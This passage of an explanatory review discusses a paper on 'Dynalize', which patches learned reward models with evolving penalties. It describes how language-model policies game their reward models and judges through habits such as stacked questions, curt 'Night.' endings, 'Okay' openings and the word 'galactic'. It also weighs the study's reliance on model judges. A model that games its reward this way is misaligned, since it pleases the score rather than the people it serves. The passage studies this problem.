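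The old and new lists of exploits overlap more than Baldo and colleagues suggest when they describe the new ones as mostly different. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists under the same name, though some exploits were certainly new, such as ending conversations with a curt "Night." Retraining therefore seems to have failed both to remove some old weaknesses and to prevent new ones. The unchanged accuracy did not reveal either failure. As with ADEM, a test on ordinary replies could not show how the judge would handle replies that a policy had found by maximizing the judge's scores.

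### How far to trust the result

People shaped the reward models but had no part in the final tests. Language models wrote the penalties, applied them, played the patients and scored the results. In the counselling experiment, GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the benchmark. To check for bias, the researchers had two other language models score the same conversations, and both found an even larger gap at the end of training. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's bias, though all three could be biased towards the plainer style.

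About half of the final gain in counselling came from a single MindEval criterion, which covers naturalness, repeated phrases and formulaic structure, much the same things the penalties target. Scores for clinical skill and for building a relationship with the patient also rose, but by much less. The counselling data and reward model are private, so outsiders could repeat only the half of the study on stories.

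The paper compares Dynalize only with training on the reward model alone, so we can't tell whether a fixed list of penalties, written once after a trial run, would have worked as well. The retraining experiment gives some reason to doubt it, because a new exploit would not be on the list.

Dynalize also acts only after a habit has appeared. The "Okay" openings spread just as fast as before until a penalty covered them. The most common habits continued at low rates until the end. A fault will go unpenalised, however much the policy gains from it, if the penalty writer doesn't identify it as a fault or if it is too rare to appear in 32 replies.

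### Hand-written, learned and patched rewards

| | Hand-written formula | Learned reward model | Reward model with evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little beyond the designer's time | Thousands of human judgements | The same, plus a language model to check every reply |
| Transparency | Anyone can read the rule | A score without a reason | Readable penalties on top of an unexplained score |
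| Coverage | The few qualities its authors chose | Whatever influenced people's choices, including their biases | The same, with corrections for habits already noticed |
| Ease of gaming | Easy, often in ways a reader could predict | Easy, in ways that are hard to predict | Harder, but each new habit pays until a penalty covers it |

The hand-written formulas deserve more credit than their results suggest. A careful reader of the 2016 rewards could work out before any training that easy questions, farewells and sudden changes of subject would score well, whereas nobody could have predicted from looking at the story-writing reward model that the word "galactic" would. Formulas are also still a good way to handle faults that a program can count exactly, such as a repeated turn.

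A learned reward is worth the effort for qualities that people recognise but can't define, such as tact or good timing. Both counselling policies improved at first by following the psychologists' preferences. No list of penalties could have produced that improvement, because a penalty only describes what to avoid. A policy could avoid all 20 of the counselling penalties by saying very little.
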